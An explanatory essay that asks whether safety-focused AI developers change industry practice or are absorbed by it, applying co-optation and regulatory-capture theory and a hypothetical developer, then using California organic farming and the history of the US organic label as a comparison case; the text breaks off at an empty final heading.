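# Do safety-focused AI developers change their industry or get absorbed by it?

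## The question and five tests for answering it

A safety-focused AI developer is a company or laboratory whose founders or managers claim that it puts safety ahead of speed or profit. OpenAI made such a claim when it began as a nonprofit in 2015, and so did Anthropic, which several former OpenAI employees started in 2021. Both have since become frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. DeepMind's founders were also concerned about safety, and Google bought their laboratory in 2014.

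Most frontier developers now publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on how the company will test for and limit catastrophic risks from its models. A typical framework names a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon. It describes the tests that would reveal the ability and lists the safeguards the company must have ready before going further with a model that has it. Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, before any law required one.

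People who worry about AI risk disagree about how safety-focused developers affect the rest of the industry. One view is that a careful developer at the frontier makes the others more careful. It has to be at the frontier because rivals have no reason to imitate a company with weak models. If it shows that a precaution is affordable, customers, employees and legislators can ask other companies why they lack it. Anthropic calls this kind of competition a "race to the top".

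The opposing view is that a careful developer's dependence on outside money forces it either to act like everyone else or to fall behind, where nobody copies it. Only very large technology companies and investors can finance the computing power a frontier model needs, and they want a return. If a developer holds a model back, its funders can take their money to a competitor that will not. An unusual corporate structure or a written policy gives little protection, on this view, because the people who run the company can change either one when it becomes expensive. Some critics add that the developer's good reputation does harm in the meantime, because legislators who think companies are already restraining themselves feel less need to pass laws.

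The first group hopes for upward influence, in which rivals adopt a demanding practice because the safety-focused developer adopted it. The second group expects absorption, in which the newcomer, its staff or its rules become part of ordinary industry practice without changing that practice much. Absorption often involves dilution, where a standard is weakened but keeps its name. Scholars of organic farming, which went through something similar, use the term conventionalization. Both groups expect rival companies to end up with similar-looking policies, so the similarity alone can't show which group is right.

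### Co-optation and capture

Sociologists encountered this difficulty long before AI companies existed. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), Philip Selznick studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal development agency that had to work among suspicious local interests. He defined co-optation as absorbing outsiders into an organisation's leadership or policy-making to avert a threat to its stability or existence. Sometimes the outsiders receive only titles and a share of the administrative work. But when they are strong enough to demand real power and get it, as the valley's established farm interests did, they change the organisation too. An incumbent, meaning an established firm that dominates its market, may therefore change when it absorbs a challenger.

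William Gamson gave the word a narrower meaning in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), which followed 53 American protest and reform groups active between 1800 and 1945. As Giugni (1994) explains in *The outcomes of social movements*, Gamson measured success by whether a group's opponents came to accept it as a legitimate spokesman and whether the people it spoke for gained new advantages. Combining the two measures gives four possible outcomes.

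| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Full response | Co-optation |
| No acceptance | Preemption | Collapse |

Co-optation in this sense is inclusion without gains. A safety-focused developer whose staff advise governments and speak at summits has acceptance, but it has still been co-opted if companies go on training and releasing models as before. The table also allows for a developer that goes bankrupt, or loses all standing, while its rivals adopt the precautions it asked for. Gamson calls this preemption, and it would count as upward influence even though the company failed.

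Regulatory capture is the related process in government, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it and uses them for its own benefit. The classic source is Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), whose central thesis was that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". The state can compel people, which private firms cannot do, and firms want that power used in their favor. Stigler argued that they usually prefer barriers against new competitors to cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it. His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since the board was created in 1938.

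Stigler also tried to show the pattern statistically. In the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, and railroads stood to gain from strict limits where trucks competed with them, mainly on short hauls. He found looser limits in states with long rail hauls, many farm trucks and good roads. These three factors together explained about half of the variation among the 48 states in the limits on four-wheel trucks.

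Stigler's evidence does not fully support his thesis. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that states with long rail hauls may simply have had few people per square mile. Heavy trucks endanger fewer people there, so a legislature that cared only about the public might have set the same weight limits. The federal government also deregulated airlines and trucking within a decade of the article, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that regulation is a barrier incumbents want. Carrigan and Coglianese also object that Stigler assumed a conflict between private and public interests without establishing it, even though a rule can serve both.

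This last objection matters most for safety rules. The economist Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory, accepts that a rule may improve health or safety on balance and still favour large firms. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, gives two of his examples: the American requirement that new drugs be proven safe and effective, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010. Big companies can absorb the cost of compliance far more easily than small ones, and many small banks left the market after 2010. A large AI developer that campaigns for a safety law may therefore be spreading a precaution, protecting its position, or both. Its support for the law is poor evidence either way, and the law's content is a better guide, especially what it requires and which companies it covers.

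### How newcomers and incumbents change each other

Business scholars have studied the same encounter in markets for "green" and ethical goods. Hockerts and Wüstenhagen (2009) describe four phases in *Greening Goliaths versus Emerging Davids*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2010. First, small firms run by idealists launch a product such as organic food or fairly traded coffee. A few premium incumbents notice the early growth and add a similar line. Then more businesslike start-ups appear, with professional investors and plans to expand. Finally, mass-market companies enter and cut costs along the supply chain, as Walmart did with organic food.

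Small firms try to keep a standard demanding and to go on raising it, partly out of conviction and partly because a small, strict niche is less likely to attract a large competitor. Incumbents want a less ambitious standard that stays fixed. They also want it written down, because they lack the newcomers' reputation and need a label for credibility. Hockerts and Wüstenhagen give the example of Kraft, a food company that adopted the Rainforest Alliance label for its coffee. The label let Kraft enter the ethical market without the guaranteed minimum price, advance payment and long-term contracts that the Fair Trade Labelling Organization required. The Fair Trade body then began to relax some of its standards under pressure from the cheaper schemes.

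Hockerts and Wüstenhagen are nonetheless optimistic. They think an industry changes further when small firms supply ambition and large firms supply reach than it would with either alone. They built their model from 14 earlier studies of fair trade, organic food, renewable energy and microfinance, which they call anecdotal evidence. The studies show that the sequence occurs, but because they cover successful niches, they provide little evidence of how often the industry ends up better than it would otherwise have been.

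*What is protective space?* (Adrian Smith and Rob Raven, 2012) focuses on the market's rules. A new technology often grows up in a niche, where subsidies or committed buyers shield it from ordinary competition. It can leave by becoming competitive under the existing rules, which the paper calls "fit and conform". Or its advocates can change the rules, so that regulation, prices or public expectations reward what the niche valued, which the paper calls "stretch and transform". An AI developer that wins business customers because its models are dependable has fitted into the existing market. It may grow very large that way while its rivals remain free to behave as before. If it persuades a legislature to require safety testing of every frontier developer, it has changed the rules for all of them.

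Neither account quite covers a newcomer that becomes one of the dominant firms. Kungl (2025), in *Incumbent firms in sustainability transitions*, allows for this by defining incumbents by their position at a given moment. Tesla, for example, was a challenger in the early research on electric cars and is an incumbent now. After reviewing 174 case studies, Kungl concluded that incumbents mostly play ambivalent roles that shift over time. He sorted 41 of the cases into six types, with only two cases in the type that clearly supports the transition, five in the type that clearly obstructs it, and 34 somewhere between. The same caution about simple labels applies to a safety-focused developer that has reached the top of its market.

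Companies can also grow alike without persuading one another. DiMaggio and Powell, in *The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprinted in 2000), distinguished three pressures that make organisations in the same field more similar. Coercive pressure comes from laws, funders and powerful customers. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, which leads managers who do not know what works to copy whoever seems to know. Normative pressure comes from the professions, because people with the same training carry the same ideas from employer to employer. All three operate in AI, where researchers change companies often and nobody is sure which safeguards are sufficient.

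None of the three requires the shared practice to achieve anything. Johnson, in *The Responsible AI Cage*, applies this point to the many ethics principles and advisory boards that organisations now produce. He argues that much of this activity signals membership of a responsible field, and that whether it changes any decision is secondary. This is Johnson's impression, and he has no data on how often such documents change what a company does. But the warning also applies to safety frameworks, because a company can copy a framework much more easily than the restraint it describes.

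### Five tests

Five questions separate the possibilities. They apply to a food label as well as to an AI company's policy.

1. Did rivals adopt the practice? Published policies and their dates usually answer this. The answer should cover the largest firms, because a precaution that only small companies share leaves most of the market as it was.

2. Did they adopt its costly part? Publishing a document costs little. Delaying a product, turning away a customer or giving an outsider a veto costs a good deal. Kraft's coffee carried an ethical label without the minimum price, and the minimum price was the expensive part.

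3. Did the originator keep it? A developer may weaken its own rule because rivals never matched it, or after they have matched an earlier version. Dilution leaves the title in place, so the only reliable check is to compare successive texts and what the company did under each.

4. Would it have happened anyway? This is the hardest of the five. Gamson's critics complained, in Giugni's account, that a group's success depends on outside forces as well as on the group. Jack Goldstone reanalysed the same 53 groups and found that organisation and tactics had no effect on success; he thought that broad national crises mattered instead. Gamson disputed this, and scholars using other methods have largely supported him. If experts can disagree so completely about 53 finished cases, a confident answer about a handful of AI companies is out of reach. Timing helps, as do rivals' own explanations and the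 presence or absence of another cause, such as a pending law or a public scandal.

5. Can anyone now enforce it? A company can rewrite a voluntary policy whenever its leaders choose. A statute, a contract or an auditor with real powers gives somebody else the means to object. Enforcement has its own trap, which is that a law may fix the practice at the level that incumbents find comfortable. It matters whether the law sets a floor, a minimum that others may exceed, or a ceiling, which forbids anyone to demand more.

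An invented case shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose a developer called Larch promises to give outside testers sixty days with every new model and to let them veto its release. Within a year, its four main rivals announce "independent pre-release testing", but their testers get three days and no veto. The rivals had begun drafting these policies before Larch made its promise, because a large government customer had told its suppliers to expect questions about testing. Two years later, Larch cuts its sixty days to a week and reduces the veto to advice, but keeps the policy's name. No law or contract obliges any of the five companies to continue testing.

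Every major competitor of Larch now has independent testing, so the case passes the first of the five tests, but it fails the other four. The rivals never adopted the delay or the veto, and Larch gave up both. The government customer would have brought about the three-day tests even without Larch, and all five companies can drop testing at any time.

If there had been no government customer and the rivals had acted only because Larch embarrassed them, their three-day tests would exist because of Larch. Three days may be enough to catch a serious fault in a model that would otherwise have gone straight to the public. Larch would then have had some upward influence, even though it was also absorbed over the same two years and ended much closer to its rivals than to its original promise. Influence and absorption can occur together, in different proportions. If a legislature had written the sixty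 days and the veto into law before Larch abandoned them, the industry would have kept them even though Larch no longer wanted them.

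## Organic farming in California: how growth changed the growers

Organic farmers grow food without synthetic pesticides or fertilisers. They feed the soil with compost and manure, rotate their crops, and rely on healthy soil and natural predators to limit pests. The method took shape in Switzerland and Britain in the 1940s. It reached a wider public only in the 1980s, once the damage from intensive farming had become obvious (Darnhofer, Lindenthal and colleagues, *Conventionalisation of organic farming practices*, 2010).

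California's organic growers came largely out of the 1960s counterculture. Alan Chadwick, a Shakespearean actor, began an organic programme at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 1967, and many future farmers apprenticed there. In 1973 about fifty growers formed California Certified Organic Farmers (CCOF), which ran the first organic certification programme in the United States. *Fast food/organic food* (Guthman, 2003) reports that most of these early farmers saw their work as an alternative to fast, industrial food. They objected to chemicals, and many also wanted to sell directly to people nearby, for example through weekly vegetable boxes, rather than to distant supermarkets.

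By 2001 the largest grower of organic produce in North America was a California company with 7,000 organic acres, additional land in Mexico, and partnerships with major conventional vegetable firms. Organic farming had come to resemble the farming it was meant to replace, a change scholars call "conventionalization."

### Seventy interviews between field and shop

The idea comes from Buck, Getz and Guthman, three researchers at Berkeley. Between October and December 1995, they interviewed about seventy people who grew, packed, shipped, sold or regulated organic vegetables in northern California. They reported their findings in *Consolidating the Commodity Chain* (1996). The journal version, *From Farm to Table* (1997), started a debate that lasted more than a decade.

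Early organic farmers tried to keep their soil fertile with materials from their own farms, but by 1995 many were buying fertiliser. One product made in California combined Norwegian kelp, Texan bat guano and bone meal from Iowa. The ingredients were natural, but transporting them took a good deal of fuel. The researchers use the term "appropriation" for this process, in which a company takes over a job that farmers used to do themselves and sells them the result.

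The farms varied enormously. One grower near San Francisco had 24 acres and delivered purple Peruvian potatoes and speciality beets to an exclusive restaurant. A carrot company had 45,000 acres, 1,500 of them organic. It grew the organic carrots in the desert in winter and moved to higher ground in summer, as conventional vegetable companies do. The largest firms often left the riskier work of growing to smaller contractors and kept the washing, packing and selling, where profits were safer.

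Small growers produced too little, and too unusual a mix of crops, for the wholesale trade, so they sold at farmers' markets, by subscription, or directly to restaurants. Larger farms used ordinary distributors, paid less for transport and negotiated better prices. The distributors were merging and specialising, and more of the food crossed borders. Health-food supermarkets captured most of the retail growth.

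Buck and colleagues wrote that agribusiness had entered the most profitable parts of the trade, but that most organic food still came from people whose methods and beliefs ran against conventional farming. State records for the early 1990s support this account. About 64% of California's organic growers grossed under $10,000 a year, and fewer than 1% grossed over $1 million. The interviews covered vegetables, the fastest-growing part of the business, in the region where change was likely to show first, so they may not reflect organic farming across the state.

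### How the premium became a squeeze

The process starts with defining what counts as organic. Somebody has to decide whether an organic farmer may use sulphur or strychnine, which both occur in nature, or manure from cattle injected with hormones. Inspectors can check a list of materials far more easily than they can judge how well a farmer looks after the land, so the rules came to focus on materials. CCOF wrote private standards, and a 1990 state law set a legal baseline while a national standard was still being prepared.

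Once "organic" had a legal meaning, buyers trusted the label and paid more for it. Land had to be farmed under organic rules for three years before its crops qualified. Buck and colleagues describe the higher price as a rent, meaning extra income from something competitors cannot quickly acquire. One large lettuce company avoided the wait by buying two tracts of land that were already certified.

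The premium then drew in conventional growers. Demand had jumped in 1989 after a scare over Alar, a chemical used on apples, and that jump helped quadruple California's certified acreage. Many farmers were also looking for more valuable crops after the farm crisis of the 1980s, and those near growing cities needed to earn more from each acre to justify keeping it.

The newcomers mostly replaced banned products with permitted ones and otherwise farmed as before, which agricultural scholars call input substitution. For example, a grower who used to spray aphids with a conventional insecticide would switch to an approved one. Both this grower and an ecological farmer can sell their lettuce as organic, but the ecological farmer would try to arrange the crops so that aphids' predators live nearby, which takes longer to learn and may take land out of production.

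Guthman follows the whole sequence through one product, bagged salad leaves. In 1981 Warren Weber, one of the original hippie farmers, began selling young organic greens to Alice Waters, whose Berkeley restaurant Chez Panisse made them fashionable. Upscale supermarkets were soon charging more than $12 a pound for them. Todd Koons, who had cooked at Chez Panisse, started a brand called TKO and contracted with separate growers for each kind of leaf. Other salad companies copied his system and preferred conventional growers, whom they considered more professional and reliable.

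Under the organic rules, a grower with a contract for one kind of leaf could plant a whole field of it, and had good reason to, while still growing conventional crops next door. The greens matured quickly, so a field could produce several crops a year. The rules also allowed Chilean nitrate, a soluble fertiliser that many growers used to meet the greens' need for nitrogen. Many organic farmers disliked it because it kills soil organisms and can pollute groundwater.

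Within about five years the retail price fell from over $12 a pound to $4. In a hypothetical case, one farmer rests part of the land each year under a soil-building crop and spends $3 to produce a pound of greens, while a neighbour buys fertiliser, plants every field and spends $2. If wholesalers pay $6, both do well, and the first farmer can afford to be more careful. At $2.50, only the neighbour makes money, and the first farmer has to adopt the cheaper methods, find another crop or stop farming.

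Many of the early salad growers did find other crops. TKO went bankrupt in 1996 after expanding too fast. Then 61 people fell ill from bags of salad contaminated with *E. coli*, and the inspections and washing equipment that followed favoured companies large enough to spread the cost. The winner was Earthbound, which two Santa Cruz graduates had started by selling their own organic berries and lettuce to local restaurants. It took over TKO's land and growers, merged with better-funded partners and, as Natural Selection Foods, became the company with 7,000 organic acres. Its founders came from organic farming, so this was not simply a case of an incumbent absorbing a challenger. By then organic salad sold for too little to justify the trouble of certification, so Natural Selection and other big producers also sold non-organic mixes.

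Salad greens are unusually easy to convert to organic farming because growers pick the leaves young and had never needed many pesticides. The story therefore shows how quickly the squeeze can happen, but it probably happens more slowly elsewhere. The story also leaves out shoppers, who could now buy greens grown without synthetic pesticides for a third of the old price.

### Who converted, and why

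Guthman extended the work to the whole state in *Agrarian Dreams* (2004). According to UC Santa Cruz's *First major study of organic farming in California yields surprises*, her most surprising finding was that corporate takeovers explained less of the growth than most people supposed. Much of it came from conventional growers who tried organic methods, did well, and recruited others. They brought their technical skill, buyers and labour practices with them.

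Most growers who switched to organic had practical reasons. Organic crops paid better, and some growers feared that the government would ban the pesticides they relied on. Others worried about the pesticides' effects on themselves and people nearby. The movement's success therefore depended partly on regulators, or at least on the expectation that they would act, so it is hard to credit the organic pioneers alone.

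Guthman also partly blames the pioneers. They wrote standards that left out farmworkers' pay and conditions, which suited growers who employed the same poorly paid immigrant workers as everyone else. The price premium gave certified farmers another reason to keep others out, although the label was meant to get more land farmed organically.

Land prices added to the pressure to farm intensively. In California the price of a field reflects what the most intensive grower could earn from it. If organic crops raise those earnings, they raise rents too, and a farmer pays more to rest a field. On this account, even a committed grower who doesn't use the salad companies' methods pays a price for land based on what those methods could earn.

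Sales have moved in the direction Guthman described. In 1992, California's 1,159 registered organic farms sold between $75 million and $85 million worth of food, or about $70,000 each. By 2022, the state had just over 3,000 organic farms with $3.7 billion in sales, or about $1.2 million each (Butterfield and Galt 2026, *New estimates show the first decline in California's organic share of cropland*). Inflation accounts for some of the rise, the two surveys counted farms differently, and a few very large farms pull up the average. Even so, the average organic farm in 2022 had higher sales than 99% of those in 1992.

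### Objections from Germany, Australia and Austria

Scholars elsewhere doubted that California's experience was universal. Some argued that the organic sector would split instead of converging on the conventional model. Large companies would mass-produce a few profitable crops, while small farms survived by growing many crops for local customers who valued them. Buck and colleagues had noticed this division themselves. Researchers in New Zealand suggested that small and large growers could even help each other, since large firms pay for research and open new markets. Guthman replied that small farms cannot stay separate for long, because big companies sell into many of the same markets and lower the price for everyone.

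Australian evidence fits neither prediction well. *The 'Conventionalisation' Thesis Reconsidered* (Lockie and Halpin, 2005) reports a survey of 397 certified organic farmers and 434 conventional ones. The organic farms differed greatly in size, but large and small organic growers held similar values and were equally willing to sell directly to local customers. The large growers were also no better placed to gain market share by expanding faster. The survey is good evidence against the assumption that big organic farmers must be cynical. It is weaker evidence about farming methods, since growers can sincerely hold an ideal but be unable to afford to follow it when prices are low.

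*Organic agriculture and the conventionalization hypothesis* (Best, 2008), which surveyed 973 organic farmers in three regions of West Germany in spring 2004, found more support for the Californian account. Recently converted farms were more specialised and slightly larger than established ones, and a growing share of their owners did not hold pro-environmental views. A few very large, highly specialised farms had also gone organic. Yet the great majority of organic farmers, both new and established, still cared strongly about the environment, and Best called the trend only "incipient".

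Best also surveyed 826 conventional farmers. In *Are the motives of recent adopters in line with the conventionalisation hypothesis?* (2006), Best reports that new organic farmers cared less about high yields, market prices and easy weed control than farmers who had decided against converting, and more about avoiding chemicals. They were also keener on subsidies. If conventionalization were far advanced, the two groups should have wanted much the same things.

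Comparing old and new converts is flawed because people change after they convert. A farmer with twenty years of organic experience may have started out as indifferent to ecology as this year's recruit. Interviews with American dairy farmers suggest this happens often. Anderson (2019), in *Inside the Black Box of the Agricultural Treadmill*, spoke to 86 people, 60 of them farmers, and found that many had feared or despised organic methods and converted only for the higher milk price. They grew enthusiastic once their cows became healthier without antibiotics. An official at Organic Valley, a large dairy cooperative, guessed that about 80% of its members had changed in this way, though she had an obvious interest in saying so.

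Anderson calls the process "organification", the reverse of conventionalization. It means that an influx of farmers who want only the premium need not permanently dilute a movement. But most of the converts still rejected environmentalism in general and denied climate change, even though climate change harms organic farms in particular.

Darnhofer and colleagues argue, more fundamentally, that researchers often measured the wrong things. Many treated larger farms as a sign of conventionalization, even though the average organic farm in the European Union covered 38.7 hectares in 2005, compared with 16.0 hectares for all farms. An organic farm that grew was therefore becoming less like the average conventional farm. Researchers also lacked good records of early organic farms, so the picture of them as small, mixed and idealistic was partly guesswork.

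Averages can also mislead when different kinds of farms become organic. Until 2000 most of Austria's organic farms were dairy farms on grassland. Then crop farms began to convert, and few of them had ever kept animals. The average number of livestock per organic farm fell, but it could have fallen even if no farmer had sold any animals, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that farmers were retreating from the ideal of mixed farming.

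They propose judging changes by their effect on organic principles. A farmer who buys a better mechanical weeder has become more professional. One who stops growing clover because it earns little, and buys fertiliser to replace the nitrogen it supplied, has put profit ahead of the principle that a farm should maintain its own soil. They count only the second change as conventionalization. They have only outlined this test and have not applied it to real farms, but the distinction is also useful outside agriculture. An AI company that hires salespeople and lawyers as it grows has become more professional, while one that drops a safeguard to meet a launch date has put commercial goals ahead of safety.

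They judged that the available European data could neither confirm nor refute the conventionalization thesis. They list worrying signs, such as intensive organic pig and poultry farming in the Netherlands and higher nitrate levels in organic carrots, but they also cite a Europe-wide study which concluded that conventionalization was not yet dominant. European farmers receive public payments for looking after the landscape, which may protect them from the price pressure that Californian growers face.

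### Did organic farming change conventional farming?

These studies are all about what growth did to organic farmers. If organic farming also influenced the wider industry, conventional farmers should have changed their methods. The clearest evidence comes from Kern County, one of the most valuable crop-growing counties in the United States, because California requires farmers to report the pesticides they use on each field.

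Many conventional farmers did change their practices on the part of their land they converted to organic. In *Identifying and characterizing pesticide use on 9,000 fields of organic agriculture*, Larsen, Powers and McComb (2021) matched certification records to pesticide reports from 2013 to 2019. Farms with both organic and conventional fields averaged 1,240 hectares, about four times the size of purely conventional ones, so organic growing had spread to big operators. An organic field was about 31 percentage points less likely to receive any pesticide than a comparable conventional field.

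On fields that were sprayed, organic and conventional growers used similar amounts of pesticide on average, though the organic growers used about 27% less of the products most toxic to people. The difference varied greatly by crop. Organic carrot growers who sprayed used 87% less than their conventional counterparts, while organic grape growers used more than twice as much. Input substitution is common, but the rules still keep a good deal of pesticide off the land they cover.

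Organic fields could lower or raise pesticide use on the conventional fields next door. Conventional farmers might learn from organic neighbours and spray less. Organic fields might also shelter spiders, birds and beetles that eat pests across the whole area. Or they might shelter the pests, so that the neighbours spray more.

Larsen, Noack and Powers tested these possibilities in *Spillover effects of organic agriculture on pesticide use on nearby fields* (*Science*, 2024). They studied about 14,000 fields a year in the same county and measured how much organic land lay within 2.5 kilometres of each. A simple comparison would be misleading because organic farms cluster in certain places and grow certain crops. They therefore adjusted for year, local district, crop and individual farmer, and checked whether pesticide use was unusually high or low where nearby organic land was unusually plentiful.

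A 10% increase in surrounding organic land was associated with a 3% fall in pesticide use on organic fields and a 0.3% rise on conventional ones. Most of the change was in insecticide use. Conventional farmers began to spray more only after nearby fields had become organic, which strengthens the case that organic fields caused the change. The most likely explanation is that both pests and the insects that eat them spread from organic land. Organic farmers benefit from the predators, but conventional farmers kill many of them by spraying and so receive mainly the pests. This explanation is an inference from pesticide use, because nobody counted the insects.

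The rise on each conventional field is tiny, but there are far more conventional fields than organic ones. Larsen and colleagues simulated the total and found that a small amount of organic land scattered across a region can increase overall insecticide use compared with having none. Organic crops covered about 5.5% of Kern's permitted farmland in 2019. If those fields were evenly scattered, that share would be small enough for overall use to rise. If organic crops covered 20%, insecticide use would fall by about 10% with the organic fields grouped together and by about half as much with them dispersed. National data, though much cruder, also show a rise followed by a fall.

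This effect is biological, and it is little evidence of whether farmers admire or imitate one another. If conventional growers in Kern were learning from organic neighbours to spray less, that influence was too weak to outweigh the extra pests. Earlier claims of wider influence have not held up well either. One organic industry leader told Guthman that salad mix had done more to cut pesticide use in California than all the campaigns for pesticide reform, but Guthman notes that pesticide use in the state rose sharply in the 1990s.

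Organic farming's effect on agriculture as a whole therefore depends largely on how much land and trade it covers. American shoppers spent $70.1 billion on organic food in 2025, or 6.1% of all food sales, according to industry figures in Organic Grower (2026). Worldwide organic sales reached €145 billion in 2024, including €60.4 billion in the United States, according to FiBL (2026), a Swiss research institute for organic agriculture. Organic farming covered about 4% of European Union farmland in 2005, and EU policy now aims for 25%.

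Organic farmland in the United States has grown more slowly than organic sales. In 2022, American farmers had about 5 million acres of organic crops and 3 million of organic pasture, roughly 1% of the country's farmland. Domestic production has stagnated while demand grows, and imports fill the gap, according to Ingredients Network's *Organic food sales up in the US and UK* (2026). A Californian who buys organic food may therefore be supporting a farm in another country, without changing how nearby land is farmed.

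Organic cropland has stalled even in California, which has more organic farms than any other state. Butterfield and Galt used CCOF's records to separate cropland from grazing land, which the state's figures had combined. Most of the recent growth in organic acreage came from grazing and other animal production, but few ranchers had used many chemicals on pasture before converting. On cropland, where converting makes a larger difference, the organic share fell for the first time and stood at 4.5% in 2022. The state's target is 20% by 2045. Butterfield and Galt think market demand can do little more to expand organic cropland, and that reaching the target will take new public policy.

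## The US organic label: how a standard was written, weakened and defended

The organic premium depends on shoppers' trust in the label. Private certifiers originally wrote the US rules for using it, and the federal government took over in 2002. Farmers, food companies and consumer groups have fought over the rules throughout, because a small change in wording can determine which companies earn the higher price.

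Jaffee and Howard (2010), in *Corporate Cooptation of Organic and Fair Trade Standards*, compared these fights with similar ones over fair trade goods. They argue that the success of both movements attracted large companies, which joined and then pressed for standards less threatening to their profits and usual practices.

### From private seals to a federal rule

The organic movement turned to written standards in the early 1970s, when some sellers were passing off ordinary food as organic. Shoppers can't recognise an organic carrot by looking at it, so certifiers wrote process standards, which are rules about what a farmer does and uses, and sent inspectors to the farm. *Comparing sustainability claims with assurance in organic agriculture standards* (Ascui, Farmery and Gale, 2020) examined three such standards, two Australian and one international. All three had firm procedures for checking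 the bans on synthetic chemicals and genetic engineering. They also had requirements on biodiversity and animal welfare, but did not specify how an inspector should verify them.

By the late 1980s, American certifiers and state governments were using many definitions of "organic". A company making organic soup might buy ingredients under several seals without knowing whether they meant the same thing. Congress responded with the Organic Foods Production Act of 1990, which required the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) to write one national standard. Private certifiers would still inspect farms but would need USDA accreditation.

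The Act also created the National Organic Standards Board, whose fifteen members include farmers, food handlers, a certifier, a scientist, consumer advocates and environmentalists. USDA cannot permit a new synthetic substance in organic production unless the board recommends it. On most other questions the board can only advise.

USDA took seven years to produce a draft, which it published in December 1997. The draft did not rule out irradiation, sewage sludge or genetic engineering, all of which organic farmers widely rejected. The public sent 275,603 comments, most of them hostile. In March 2000 the department published a new draft that prohibited all three, and it drew 40,774 comments. USDA issued the final rule that December, and farms and food companies had until October 2002 to comply.

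USDA's *National Organic Program* (2000), the final rule with its official commentary, traces its definition of sewage sludge to comments on the 1997 draft. Commenters also persuaded USDA to include conserving biodiversity in its definition of organic production and to define pasture as land that farmers manage to provide feed.

The final rule also limited how strict a certifier could be. Until then, a certifier could ask more of its farmers than its competitors did, and growers who wanted a stricter seal could choose that one. An accredited certifier may still have its own seal, but it can't require anyone using it to follow practices beyond the federal rules. The current text, in eCFR's *General requirements for accreditation*, makes an exception only where a state has stricter requirements that the Secretary of Agriculture has approved. Certifiers must also accept qualified applicants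 of any size, as far as their capacity allows.

A certifier that believes hens should go outdoors every day of the year can say so in its newsletter, but it has to give its organic seal to an egg company that does only what USDA requires. USDA does let certifiers run separate schemes that make no organic claim, so the same certifier could also offer a "pasture-raised" seal.

A single standard lets the soup company buy from any certified farm and prevents established growers from using a strict private seal to keep newcomers out. But the ceiling also stopped certifiers from competing to be stricter. Anyone who wanted a higher standard now had to get it adopted in Washington, where companies could hire lobbyists to push for a lower one.

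### Two riders and a lawsuit

An attempt to weaken the standard came within four months. Feed is the largest cost of raising chickens, and Fieldale Farms, a poultry company in Georgia, wanted to sell organic chicken without paying for organic feed. In February 2003 its allies in Congress slipped a rider (a provision on an unrelated subject) into a large spending bill. The rider stopped USDA from spending money to enforce the organic feed requirement unless organic feed was available at no more than twice the price of ordinary feed, though it left the text of the standard unchanged. If ordinary feed cost $200 a ton and organic feed $450, a farmer could have bought ordinary feed and still sold the birds as organic.

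Organic farmers and consumers protested, and so did companies that had already paid for organic feed. Congress repealed the rider in April.

The next big challenge came from Arthur Harvey, an organic blueberry grower and inspector in Maine, who sued USDA in 2002, arguing that the final rule was looser than the 1990 Act. In January 2005 a federal appeals court agreed with him on several points, most importantly that the Act did not allow synthetic ingredients in processed food labelled "organic". USDA had been permitting a list of them. Manufacturers would have had to change their recipes or use the lesser label "made with organic ingredients".

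The Organic Trade Association, the industry's main lobby, asked Congress to change the law, and in autumn 2005 Congress attached a rider to the agriculture spending bill that allowed synthetic ingredients in organic processing. Supporters said the rider restored the rules companies had followed since 2002 and that the board would still have to approve each substance. Opponents objected that Congress had undone a court victory without a public hearing.

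The feed rider lasted two months, while the 2005 rider became permanent, probably in part because more companies stood to gain from it. The feed rider would have helped a single company undercut others that were paying the full cost of meeting the standard. In 2005 much of the processing industry wanted the change, and few shoppers had strong opinions about synthetic baking ingredients.

### Cows without much grass

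Aurora Organic Dairy, a Colorado company with thousands of cows, supplied supermarket chains with store-brand organic milk. The 2000 rule required that cows have access to pasture, but USDA had set no minimum amount of grazing. The Cornucopia Institute, a farm policy watchdog, complained in 2005 that Aurora's cows spent most of their time in feedlots. In April 2007 USDA alleged fourteen wilful violations and proposed to revoke the company's organic certification.

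The two sides settled that August. Aurora agreed to reduce the herd at its main Colorado farm, provide more pasture and accept a year of closer supervision. It admitted no wrongdoing, paid no fine and kept its certification. Small dairy farmers, who were paying for land so their own cows could graze, thought the settlement was far too lenient.

The dispute led to a clearer rule in 2010, when USDA required organic cattle to graze for at least 120 days a year and to get at least 30% of their feed from pasture during the grazing season. An inspector can check those figures against a farm's records. Companies could interpret the earlier wording, "access to pasture", almost as they liked, so for eight years they could weaken the standard without anyone amending the text.

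### Who sits on the board

Companies could also influence the standard through the people who advised on it. In 2005 USDA gave an employee of General Mills, the food manufacturer, a board seat reserved for consumer interests. She stepped down after consumer groups objected, but the department later appointed her to the scientist's seat.

Something similar happened to the farmers' seats. The 1990 Act reserved them for people who owned or operated an organic farm, but USDA gave some of them to employees of large produce companies. Congress settled the resulting argument in 2018 by changing the law to allow this, and USDA now invites nominations from farm owners "or employees of such individuals". An employee who runs an organic field may know as much about it as the owner, but also answers to an employer, and large companies can more easily spare someone for the board's long meetings.

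In 2013, USDA changed how the board votes on synthetic substances on the permitted list, which come up for review every five years. Previously, a substance was removed unless two-thirds of the board voted to renew it, so if all fifteen members voted, six could remove it. Now a substance stays unless two-thirds vote to remove it, so six members can keep it. This made the list harder to shorten, even if the board's membership and other standards stayed the same.

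The White House and USDA have the final say over appointments to the board. According to the Cornucopia Institute's *Recap of the Spring 2026 National Organic Standards Board Meeting* (2026), political appointees clear the candidates in a process closed to the public, and the institute had to file a freedom of information request to learn who had been nominated. Five members, including the only certifier and two consumer advocates, finished their terms in January 2026, and USDA did not name replacements at the time. Organic Insider, an industry newsletter, reported that USDA had never before failed to fill regular vacancies in the programme's 25 years, and that the gap raised doubts about whether the board could legally act. The seats stayed empty for nearly seven months, according to the National Organic Coalition's *NOC Welcomes Five New Members to the National Organic Standards Board*.

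### Hydroponics and hens

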